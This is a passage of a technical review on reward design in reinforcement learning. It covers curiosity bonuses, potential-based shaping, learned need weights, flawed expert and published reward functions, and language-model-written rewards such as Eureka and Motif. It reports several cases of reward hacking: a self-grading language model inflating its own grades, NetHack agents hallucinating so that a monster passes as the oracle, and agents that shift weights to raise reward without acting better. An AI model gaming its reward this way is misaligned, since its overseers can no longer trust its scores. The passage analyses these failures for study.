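averaged over the tokens of the answer. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. A reward for low entropy works similarly. Neither formula contains the correct answer, so a confident mistake earns as much as a confident truth.

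Such a reward can improve a model that is usually right when it is confident. If a model answers one kind of question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, training that strengthens the more likely answer would raise its accuracy towards 100%, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the same training would lower its accuracy towards 0. Once the model is certain of its answers, it can raise the reward further only by changing something else, such as by writing text that is easier to predict. The same formula can therefore produce an early gain and a later collapse.

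A model that grades its own answers can similarly learn to write answers that it overrates. If the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, training on the answers also changes the grader, and the grades can rise without the answers improving.

Self-certainty is almost the reverse of curiosity, because it is high when the model is sure, while a prediction-error reward is high when the agent is surprised. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four ingredients that computational accounts of curiosity share: a model that learns to predict the environment, updates to that model from current experience, a reward for improving it, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. Self-certainty involves no prediction about an environment, so a language model can earn the reward without finding anything out.

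Language models that act in an environment need to explore. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to turn on a red light bulb in ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments. The bulb was in another room, but with ordinary reinforcement learning the model kept trying to focus on a bulb that wasn't there, and more training did not help.

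EMPO² has the model write short tips about its failed attempts and consult them later. It also adds a bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of similar situations the model has already been in. EMPO² averaged 75.9 out of 100 across the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 33.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues then varied the bonus on a paint-mixing task. Halving it made learning slower and smoother, and doubling it made learning slightly unstable. Replacing it with RND also changed the learning curve, but all four versions ended at a similar level. Without a bonus, the model stopped improving at a lower level. On this task, having some reward for novelty mattered more than which formula produced it.

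This is evidence that the choice of formula is not decisive, though it comes from one model and one task. Both formulas that Liu and colleagues compared reward unfamiliar situations, and the tips also helped the model to explore. The paint task had no source of endless novelty like the random half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid. Where rare situations are usually worth visiting, most novelty formulas will reward similar behavior.

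### Where the formulas and their purpose separate

In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) compare machine curiosity with the human desire to know one particular thing. Someone reading a novel may wonder how a dark stain got onto a wall. The reader looks for that answer and stops wondering when the book provides it. After finishing the book, the reader goes back to the shop for another instead of rereading it. Ady and colleagues argue that existing methods for machines would not reproduce this whole pattern. Rewards based on counts or prediction errors score whatever the agent happens to observe, without representing a question that an observation could answer.

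Rewards for rarity, surprise, progress and control work because these often accompany something useful to learn. But an agent that maximises one of them will tend to find situations where the reward is high and there is nothing useful to learn. The agent with the remote control found one such situation, and a confident wrong answer is another. Fixes have so far removed only particular cases. Subtracting the noise floor stops an agent from watching static, but the patterns in the learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid were arbitrary too. An agent rewarded for learning progress would memorise a wall of meaningless, unchanging patterns as readily as a map of where to find food.

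## Weighing several rewards against each other

An animal can't look for food, hide from a hawk and explore a new burrow all at once, so its reward-generating mechanism needs some way to compare the rewards for each. Most artificial agents simply add the rewards together. With one task reward and one intrinsic reward, the sum is

r = r_task + β r_int

Designers usually set the weight β by hand and keep it fixed throughout training, although performance depends heavily on its value, as Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*.

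For example, an agent might stand next to a goal that is worth 1 and ends the episode. It can also stay where it is and collect an intrinsic reward of 1 per step, which a β of 0.05 reduces to 0.05. With γ at 0.99, collecting this for ever is worth

0.05 + 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5

The best policy therefore never enters the goal. Waiting one step lowers the value of the goal from 1 to 0.99, a loss of 0.01, but earns a bonus of 0.05. Entering the goal at once is better only if β is below 0.01, or below 0.001 if γ is 0.999. The effect of curiosity on the policy depends on the discount factor and on how long the bonus lasts, so a β that looks small, such as 0.05, can still have a large effect.

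Many intrinsic rewards shrink with experience. If the bonus were 0.05/√N on the Nth visit, it would fall to 0.01 on the 25th, and the agent would then enter the goal. But a room with a hundred equally unfamiliar spots could delay the agent for about 2,500 steps, and a noisy television could delay it forever.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used *shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide an agent towards a task. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal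 and received no penalty on the rest.

A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified example in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal beyond the last position gives 100. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn far more than 100 by repeating this.

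The cure is to subtract 3 for every step back. Going forward and back then costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) put this in general form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following reward for a move from s to s′:

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. To see why *potential-based shaping* leaves the best policy unchanged, let Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on be the potentials along the agent's path. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

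(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

This sum also telescopes. Every potential after the first cancels, leaving only −Φ₀, which is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The drive reductions in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory look similar but lack the γ in front of the new potential, so they leave a penalty that the agent can reduce by keeping its needs low.

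Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the remaining values are then all zero and there is little left to learn. A designer who knew that function would already have solved the task, but a rough guess, such as the negative distance to the goal, can still help. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of future reward are the potentials. This kind of shaping therefore changes an agent's initial expectations without adding a new goal.

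The size of a potential-based reward can't change which policy is best, so its weight should matter less. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested this on a humanoid robot. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly more than ordinary shaping did, but they were much less sensitive to scale, which made them easier to tune.

This protection also limits how well potential-based bonuses can model innate values. Such a bonus gives an agent without a task no reason to explore, so it can't model a monkey that works at a puzzle for its own sake.

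### Why curiosity does not fit the formula

When the discount factor γ is 1, potential-based rewards add up to zero over any path that returns to its starting state. Most intrinsic rewards don't have this property. For example, a mouse that walks from its nest to the tunnel and back gets a bonus for each visit, and no negative reward cancels these bonuses.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) give a more basic reason in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. Bonuses for novelty and surprise usually depend on the agent's whole history, often through networks that are still learning. The same step into the tunnel may earn a large bonus on Monday and almost none on Friday, so no function of the step alone can reproduce the bonus. Researchers had already extended the theorem to potentials that change with time, but not to everything an intrinsic reward may depend on.

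When an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, N, the potentials no longer cancel completely, and the sum includes γᴺΦ(s_N). An agent can raise this term by finishing in a state with a high potential, whether or not that helps with the task. Setting the final potential to zero removes this incentive.

A method from 2015 was supposed to convert any ordinary reward function into a potential-based one. In 2022 a team that included one of its developers proved that it protected only the first action of an episode, so later actions could still be wrong. The team proposed PIES, which lowers the weight on the added reward to zero before training ends. This works, but the agent has to finish training without the added reward.

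Forbes and colleagues instead give the agent its bonuses during the episode and subtract them all on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. If γ is 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 received 100 steps before the end leads to a subtraction of about 0.14 on the last step. Discounted back to the moment of the bonus, that subtraction is exactly 0.05, so the agent gains nothing overall. A more general version can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. In two small grid worlds, these methods kept agents from settling on a poor policy and sometimes sped up learning. The methods require that later actions do not affect a bonus already earned, which rules out most rewards for empowerment.

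These methods did not work as well in a harder game. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their two earlier methods and PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent needs a novelty bonus to find points reliably. None did better than an agent trained on the ordinary RND bonus. Part of the problem may be that the deduction for a bonus grows with the time left in the game. The same bonus of 0.05, received 1,000 steps before the end, would lead to a deduction of more than 1,100.

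The new method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best. Suppose action A leads to a task return of 1 and action B to 0.9, and only B also leads to intrinsic rewards, worth 0.5. B's total of 1.4 would beat A's, so ADOPS cuts the intrinsic part to just under 0.1. If the intrinsic rewards were worth only 0.05, B's total would be 0.95, still below A's, and ADOPS would not change them. The potential-based methods have to make the expected intrinsic return equal for all actions, while ADOPS allows differences that don't change which action is best. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS did better than RND alone and the three earlier corrections.

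The proof for ADOPS assumes that the agent knows the true value of each action for the task. In practice, the agent estimates these values while it learns, and an agent that has never scored a point has little to base its estimates on. Other methods have a similar gap between proof and practice. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of changing rewards in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and notes that the classic guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas novelty fades and value estimates improve during training. How fast a reward can change before it destabilises the learner is still an open question.

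### Weights that change during training

If a designer can't give the intrinsic reward a safe form, they can still adjust its weight. Nguyen and Nguyen's method, ACWI, replaces the single β with a small network that computes a weight for each state. It trains the network to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the task reward the agent later collects. For example, if surprises near a locked door tend to come before success and surprises in an empty corner don't, the weight should rise near the door and fall in the corner.

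Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with five fixed weights, from 0.1 to 2, in five MiniGrid tasks. In four of them, ACWI was among the best methods and varied less between runs. A fixed weight that worked well in one task could do badly in another. In the fifth task, a large empty room, ACWI had no clear advantage. The agent almost never reached the goal early in training, so the task reward was nearly always zero and the bonus had nothing to correlate with. The method therefore helps least when task rewards are rare, which is also when the agent depends most on curiosity.

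It also requires the designer to choose some numbers. Nguyen and Nguyen set the overall strength of the bonus to 0.001 and kept the learned weights between 0.1 and 2. In two of the tasks, the weights ended up close to 0.1 and might have gone lower without that limit.

Other methods change the weights during training. *ICPO* (2025) trains language models with a reward computed from their own probabilities and changes that reward's weight on a fixed schedule. The weight rises for the first 40% of training, when unusual answers are increasingly worth learning from, and then falls because the remaining unusual answers are more likely to be noise. *SuS* (2026) uses two intrinsic rewards, one for coherent strategies and one for surprising ones, and learns a weight for each.

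ACWI can learn its weights because the task reward provides an independent standard for judging them. An animal has no assigned task, and all of its rewards are internal. Yang's innate-values model is designed to learn the weights in that situation.

### Yang's needs weights

In an earlier survey, *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, Yang (2023) named "how to formalize and quantify motivations" as a major challenge for robot designers. Yang's model takes its list of motivations from two psychological theories. Abraham Maslow arranged human needs in five levels, rising from food through safety, belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. Clayton Alderfer later grouped needs into existence, relatedness and growth.

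The model turns each need into a *utility*, a number for how much the latest action helped or hurt it. The reward is the sum of the utilities uₖ multiplied by *needs weights* nₖ:

R = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₖuₖ

Yang equates this with expected utility, in which a decision-maker multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. The two formulas look alike, but a needs weight measures how much an outcome matters, not how likely it is. In practice, treating the weights as probabilities means they must add up to 1.

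Yang tested the model in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. The agent had four utilities, each with a starting weight of 0.25: health, ammunition, the game's own reward (for example, for staying alive) and the number of enemies killed. Yang relates these to three levels of need, with safety and basic needs at the bottom, recognition in the middle and achievement at the top.

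The first of Yang's two algorithms, IV-DQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each action in the current state. IV-DQN estimates a return for each combination of an action and a set of needs weights. The agent usually picks the combination with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one. It computes its reward with the weights it has just picked, then trains the network towards

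r + γ max Q(s′, w′, a′)

Q is the estimated return, and the maximum is over both the next weights w′ and the next action a′. The agent therefore picks its weights the same way it picks its actions.

The second algorithm, IV-A2C, extends advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns a policy and a value function together. It has one network for the policy π, one for the needs weights ω and one for the utilities u. They combine into an estimate of how good a state is:

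V(s) = Σ π(a | s) ω(w | s) u(s, a)

Training adjusts both the policy and the needs weights in whichever direction raises this estimate.

Yang used four scenarios. The number of actions counts every combination of the basic moves, since the agent can turn and shoot at once:

| Scenario | What the agent has to do | Actions | Final weights in IV-A2C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend the Center | Survive in the middle of a circle while monsters appear along the wall | 8 | Near 1 on kills, near 0 on the rest |
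| Defend the Line | Survive against monsters on the opposite side of a room | 32 | Near 1 on kills, near 0 on the rest |
| Deadly Corridor | Get past three pairs of monsters to reach a green vest | 64 | About 0.6 on the vest, 0.4 on kills |
| Arena | Fight various enemies and survive as long as possible | 128 | Kills have top priority |

Yang compares the agent in the three survival scenarios to a brave hero in battle and the one in the corridor to a military spy.

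### Weights that maximise their own reward

Both algorithms search for the weights that maximize the weighted reward. Suppose an agent's utilities in a typical step are −0.2 for health, −0.1 for ammunition, 0.1 for survival and 0.5 for kills. With equal weights, the reward is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If all the weight moves to kills, the reward rises to 0.5, more than six times as much, although the agent's behavior has not changed.

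When the weights can't be negative and add up to 1, the reward is a weighted average of the utilities, so it can't be higher than the largest one. Whatever the utilities are, the reward is therefore highest when all the weight is on the largest, and a mixture can match it only if there is a tie. In a gunfight, health and ammunition mostly go down, so any weight on them lowers the reward. An agent that keeps getting shot can raise its reward by taking cover or by giving its health no weight. The second option, like the reset button in Metoyer's experiments, raises the reward without changing anything in the world.

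IV-A2C's weights in the two defence scenarios match this argument's prediction. The 0.6 and 0.4 in the corridor are harder to explain. Because the weights depend on the state, they might favour kills when a monster is near and the vest when the way is clear, which could average out to a mixture. Training might also have stopped before one weight became dominant. IV-DQN does not fit the prediction, since its weights stayed close together in both defence scenarios. Concentrating them would have raised its reward too, so training may have failed to find that solution.

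The result also fits poorly with Maslow's view that people generally attend to basic needs before higher ones. IV-A2C ended with almost no weight on safety and nearly all of it on achievement. Yang's formula doesn't put lower needs first or make a need more urgent when the agent has neglected it.

The model also doesn't explain why individuals differ. All of Yang's agents began with the same four utilities and the same weights, and the task distinguished the "hero" from the "spy". If innate values are the rewards an agent has before it learns anything, these agents' innate values were the four equal weights Yang gave them, not the final weights, which they learned.

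### The comparison with equal weights

Yang reports that the two new algorithms, IV-DQN and IV-A2C, generally scored higher than DQN, A2C and two other standard methods. The standard methods trained with the weights fixed at 0.25. IV-DQN did best in the Arena, and IV-A2C beat it in the other three scenarios.

What these results show depends on what the score measures. If it is the weighted reward, the new agents could have improved it just by changing their weights, as in the example above. If it is something independent, such as survival time, the new agents did play better than agents with equal weights, but equal weights may have been a poor choice, so the results would not show that learning the weights helped. A better control would be an ordinary A2C agent with its weights fixed from the start at the values IV-A2C reached. If that agent did as well, the benefit would come from rewarding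 kills, which a designer could have decided in advance.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on the units of each utility. If the utilities measured health in points and counted each kill as 1, an agent that lost 20 points while killing an enemy would get 0.25 × (1 − 20) = −4.75 from the two together. Measuring health as a fraction of 100 points would change that total to 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.2, making the fight worthwhile even though the weights are the same.

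Yang's model learns how to weigh a list of needs that the designer supplies. Yang found that choosing suitable utilities was "critically important" to how fast the agents learned. Poor choices disrupted learning and made both the rewards and the needs weights swing widely. *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024) tested a multi-agent version in StarCraft battles. It won more often than rival methods when seven melee fighters faced 32 enemies. In a gunfight between two teams of three, the difference was small, and Yang suspects this was because of how the utilities were designed.

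A learning rule could avoid rewarding easy successes by moving weight in the opposite direction. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to judge answers, sets a target for each part of the reward and gives more weight to the parts furthest from their targets. If two parts scored 0.9 and 0.3 and both had a target of 1, weights proportional to the gaps would be 0.125 and 0.875. Yang's rule would instead favour the part at 0.9. In *JudgePanel*'s own comparison, the adaptive weights did better than fixed ones. *JudgePanel*'s rule resembles hunger, which counts for more the longer an animal goes without food. But the rule needs sensible targets, because a part that can never reach its target would keep a high weight for ever.

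### A separate learner for each need

A *modular* agent gives each need its own learner and combines the learners' outputs when it acts, instead of adding up the rewards before learning. A hungry and thirsty mouse might have one learner that predicts food and another that predicts water. The mouse could then choose the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions.

Storing a separate value for each need lets an agent adjust quickly when its needs change. Suppose the left arm of a maze leads to 1 unit of food and no water. If a meal cuts the weight on food from 1 to 0.1, a modular mouse can immediately recalculate the value of turning left as 0.1. A mouse that has stored only the total of 1 has to relearn the arm's value by experience, unless it already knows what the arm is worth when the mouse is full. Rats that suddenly needed salt went to the salt lever without first relearning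 its value by experience, which is easier to explain if their brains keep separate predictions for different needs.

Modules can also mislead each other. Suppose the right arm leads to 1 unit of water and no food, the trial ends when the mouse reaches either, and γ is 0.9. If each learner assumes that it will control the mouse from the next step on, they predict:

| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Sum |
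| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait one step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Waiting looks best because each learner's estimate assumes that the agent will then take the actions that learner prefers. The same is true at the next step, so the mouse stands at the junction until it starves. A single learner trained on the summed reward would value waiting at no more than 0.9 and would turn at once. The modular agent can avoid the mistake if each learner bases its predictions on the actions the whole agent actually takes. If the weights are equal and the predictions are accurate, the sum of the learners' estimates then matches the single learner's estimate.

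Robot designers have long faced this problem. In behaviour-based robots, separate modules for tasks such as avoiding obstacles and charging the battery run at the same time. Yang's survey reports that most of these robots settle conflicts with a fixed order of priority, while others let the modules vote or average their outputs. Averaging can fail badly, because a robot that averages "steer left" and "steer right" may drive straight into the obstacle. A fixed order is safer, but someone still has to choose it, which amounts to choosing a set of weights.

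*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on separate learners, although its learners serve exploration rather than needs. Its method, IRPO, makes several copies of an agent's policy and briefly trains each on a different intrinsic reward, such as one for reaching distant parts of a maze. It then measures how well each copy does at the real task and changes the original policy so that future copies will do better.

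Copies that do better at the task have more influence. Each copy's weight is proportional to e^(J/τ), where J is its task return and τ is a setting between 0 and 1. If two copies score 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are about 0.65 and 0.35 when τ is 1, but the better copy gets more than 99% of the weight when τ is 0.1. As in Yang's model, weight can concentrate on a single option. But here the weights depend on task return, so a copy can't gain influence just by collecting its own intrinsic reward.

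Cho and Tran compared IRPO with several other methods in nine tasks that involved mazes or a robot arm. IRPO reached the highest final performance in seven tasks and tied for the highest in the other two. One of the other methods, DRND, trains a single policy on the task reward plus a novelty bonus. It did barely better than PPO without a bonus in four of the mazes, and it learned nothing in the robot arm task. Cho and Tran attribute this to the summed reward, which makes it hard for the agent to tell whether an action helped with the task or only led somewhere new.

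The comparison does not isolate that cause, because IRPO and DRND also used different intrinsic rewards. Another rival was a hierarchical agent that trained a separate policy on each of IRPO's intrinsic rewards and then learned when to use each policy. It beat most of the other methods in more than half of the tasks but never did better than IRPO, and it also learned nothing in the robot arm task. Training separate policies was therefore not enough on that task, and how the agent combined them also mattered. When Cho and Tran replaced IRPO's intrinsic rewards with random ones, it got worse in one maze and did about as well as before in another.

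In all of these tasks, the intrinsic rewards only helped the agent find the task reward. But a mouse has to keep eating, drinking and exploring for as long as it lives. To test whether separate learners help with that, an experiment would have to give a modular agent and a single learner the same needs, weights and amount of experience, and measure how well each keeps all of its needs met.

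## Reward functions written by experts and by language models

Someone has to write the reward terms before any method can weigh them. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes how this is usually done. The designer drafts a reward function, picks a learning algorithm and trains an agent. If the agent behaves badly, the designer changes the reward function and starts again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

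*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how researchers designed reward functions in some well-known projects. OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 learned from a weighted sum of game signals. Dota experts chose the signals and weights at the start, and the researchers adjusted them a few times. An agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's researchers first rewarded their agent in the racing game Gran Turismo for progress around the track. It learned to follow a fast opponent without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

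### The hungry and thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues tested how well experts write rewards for a much simpler task. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry.

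The 30 participants, more than half of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. A correct answer was available from the start, since every algorithm on offer could learn from a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties. One of them chose these:

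| State | What the task measures | The participant's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

When the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids used, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water, drink forever and never eat. An agent that does this gets about 0.3 per step, or 8.4 in 28 steps. An agent that reaches the food before it gets thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty gets about 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 in the same time.

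Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Most of these errors appeared only in the harder layouts; 25 of the 30 functions were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners. Booth and colleagues trace the errors to how participants thought about reward. Of the participants, 83% judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Keramati and Gutkin's drive equation avoids this error because it rewards relieving thirst and gives nothing for remaining at the target.

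### Rewards that suit only one learner

The second fault is *overfitting*, meaning here that a reward function works with the algorithm and settings its designer tested but not with others. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

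One function gave −1 in every state except the best, where it gave 0.1. Agents that learned from it were not hungry for about 94,000 training steps when γ was 0.8, but for about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. Some of this difference may not be due to overfitting, because changing γ can also change which policy is best. The result for the learning rate is easier to interpret, because the learning rate affects only how the agent learns.

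The participants' own rewards had the same problem. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several reward functions and whose final one worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had submitted a function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did clearly worse than another they had tried. This definition of overfitting is lenient because a loss with any one algorithm counts. The test also ignored the algorithm settings participants had chosen, so the figure measures how badly the rewards transferred, not whether people chose badly for their own agents.

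The poor transfer of reward functions between learners also matters for modelling animals, because evolution shaped an animal's rewards together with its way of learning. Even a perfect copy of a mouse's reward-generating mechanism might not produce mouselike behaviour in an agent that learns differently.

### A crash worth more than staying parked

Published reward functions can be wrong in more dangerous ways. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail, and proposes eight checks for a reward function. One check compares the total rewards for two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way, such as crashing halfway to the destination and staying parked. In an example from Knox's lecture, a car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for the crash, a total of 3, while the parked car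 gets 0. Knox and colleagues could make the comparison for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total.

Another check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose arriving is worth 10, crashing −50 and staying parked 0. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so driving earns more on average if fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Under all nine functions, driving would still earn more at 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, though, and they accept that real-world standards don't apply to it.

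A researcher could defend a small crash penalty by arguing that a large one would teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, notes that each extra such term gives the agent something new to exploit.

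*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions, and describes some of these checks as impractical to do by hand in complex traffic. The checks also depend on people agreeing how to rank outcomes. People agree that a parked car is better than a crashed one, but it is less clear whether a mouse should stay in its nest slightly hungry or explore at a slight risk of being eaten.

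### Eureka writes the code

In 2023 researchers handed the drafting and adjusting to a language model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the routine as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each function that runs.
3. A fitness function, F, which the designers of the task have supplied, scores every agent. For many tasks F is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
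4. A program summarises how F and each term of the best reward function changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads this summary along with the best code and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds and restarts the search five times, so it can try up to 400 reward functions for one task. Earlier automatic searches mostly adjusted numbers in a template, but GPT-4 can rewrite the formula itself. For a robot hand that had to turn an object, an early draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which would reward the hand for keeping away. A revision replaced the distance with e^(−10 × distance), which is 1 at contact and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. A later version gave this term a weight of 0.3 and the object's orientation a weight of 0.5, and subtracted a penalty for spinning too fast, with a weight of 0.2.

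Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. When GPT-4 received only F, without statistics on the separate reward terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that some candidates were the same reward with different variable names, so the search was less varied than 16 candidates per round suggests.

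Later systems extend the method. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eurekaverse has a language model write a series of increasingly difficult training environments, and the parkour skills a simulated robot learns in them carry over to a real one. *RDA* (2026) has a model visually examine the agent's behavior, whereas Eureka gives the model only numbers. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that in most such systems, the model gets feedback on how training went but must still infer which incentive caused a problem.

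Eureka needs the fitness function F to choose which of 16 drafts to keep, but F itself may be a poor standard. Ma and colleagues replaced the score with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting agent and of the agent that had scored best on F. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, which ran a little more slowly but looked safer and steadier.

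### Motif compares events

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model's preferences to create an intrinsic reward for agents playing NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The game prints a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of screens. The researchers collected messages from earlier games, paired them, and had the language model Llama 2 choose which message in each pair was the better sign, or choose neither.

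They then trained a small network to give each message a number r that fits these choices. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers for two messages, the probability of choosing the first is

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If Llama 2 chose an opening door over a bump into a wall three times out of four, the door's number would be higher than the wall's by log 3, or about 1.1. When a message appears, the agent receives its number as a reward if the number is above a threshold. The reward shrinks each time the same message appears again in a game, so the agent gains little from repeatedly opening and closing one door. This reward depends on events in the game, unlike a reward for a language model's own confidence.

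Agents trained only on Motif's reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on the score rushed downwards into danger, while those trained on Motif's reward stayed alive, fought and gained experience. The comparison is not fully independent of the score, because the messages shown to Llama 2 came from agents that were learning to maximise it. Still, Llama 2 was never given those scores, and it supplied knowledge that would have taken the agents a very long time to discover.

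The researchers could also change an agent's behaviour by adding a sentence to Llama 2's instructions. A request to favour combat produced agents that killed 150% more monsters, and a request to favour gold produced agents that collected 106% more. In terms of innate values, one sentence changed the weights of many rewards at once. But small wording changes could also have unintended effects.

In the clearest case, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained with Motif's reward added to the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made them hallucinate. They then stayed near another monster without attacking until it looked like the oracle, and the game counted the task as complete. Agents trained on the task reward alone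 did not learn to do this. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem *misalignment by composition*, because neither reward caused it on its own. When they reworded Llama 2's instructions without changing the meaning much, agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

Motif's successors have made the method more flexible. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes ONI, a system that labels messages while the agent is learning, so it needs no collection of earlier games. *MaestroMotif* (2024) creates a separate reward for each skill. Its instructions also tell the language model to refuse, above everything else, to anger the player's god. Designers have long added patches of this kind to handwritten rewards.

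NetHack's messages are also in English, so a language model can respond to "The door opens" without first finding that concept in the agent's network. That difficulty is unavoidable for the genome, because an animal's experience doesn't come with text descriptions. For a robot, a model can describe the camera images, but any error in the description becomes an error in the reward.

### Can judgement replace the score?

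It is hard to say what F should be for innate values. Evolution's standard is reproductive success over a whole life, which would be the wrong standard for a household robot. A designer may have no measurable outcome to use in deciding how curious an agent should be or how much it should care about approval.

People can recognise good behaviour without having a formula for it. Mathewson argues that rewards have always come from human judgement, and that researchers need better ways to turn that judgement into numbers. A language model might even do the judging. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes a system called CARD, in which the model checks whether an agent's behaviour matches the goal. The paper concludes that reward design can become fully autonomous.

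Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this reply well in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They asked for agents that would win races while showing good sportsmanship, and gave the system no fitness function. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, and GPT-4.1 compared videos and driving data from the trained agents to pick the best one in each round. In the main version, a person then commented on that agent in words, while in another version a language model wrote the comments. A third version had human comments but trained an agent on only one reward per round.

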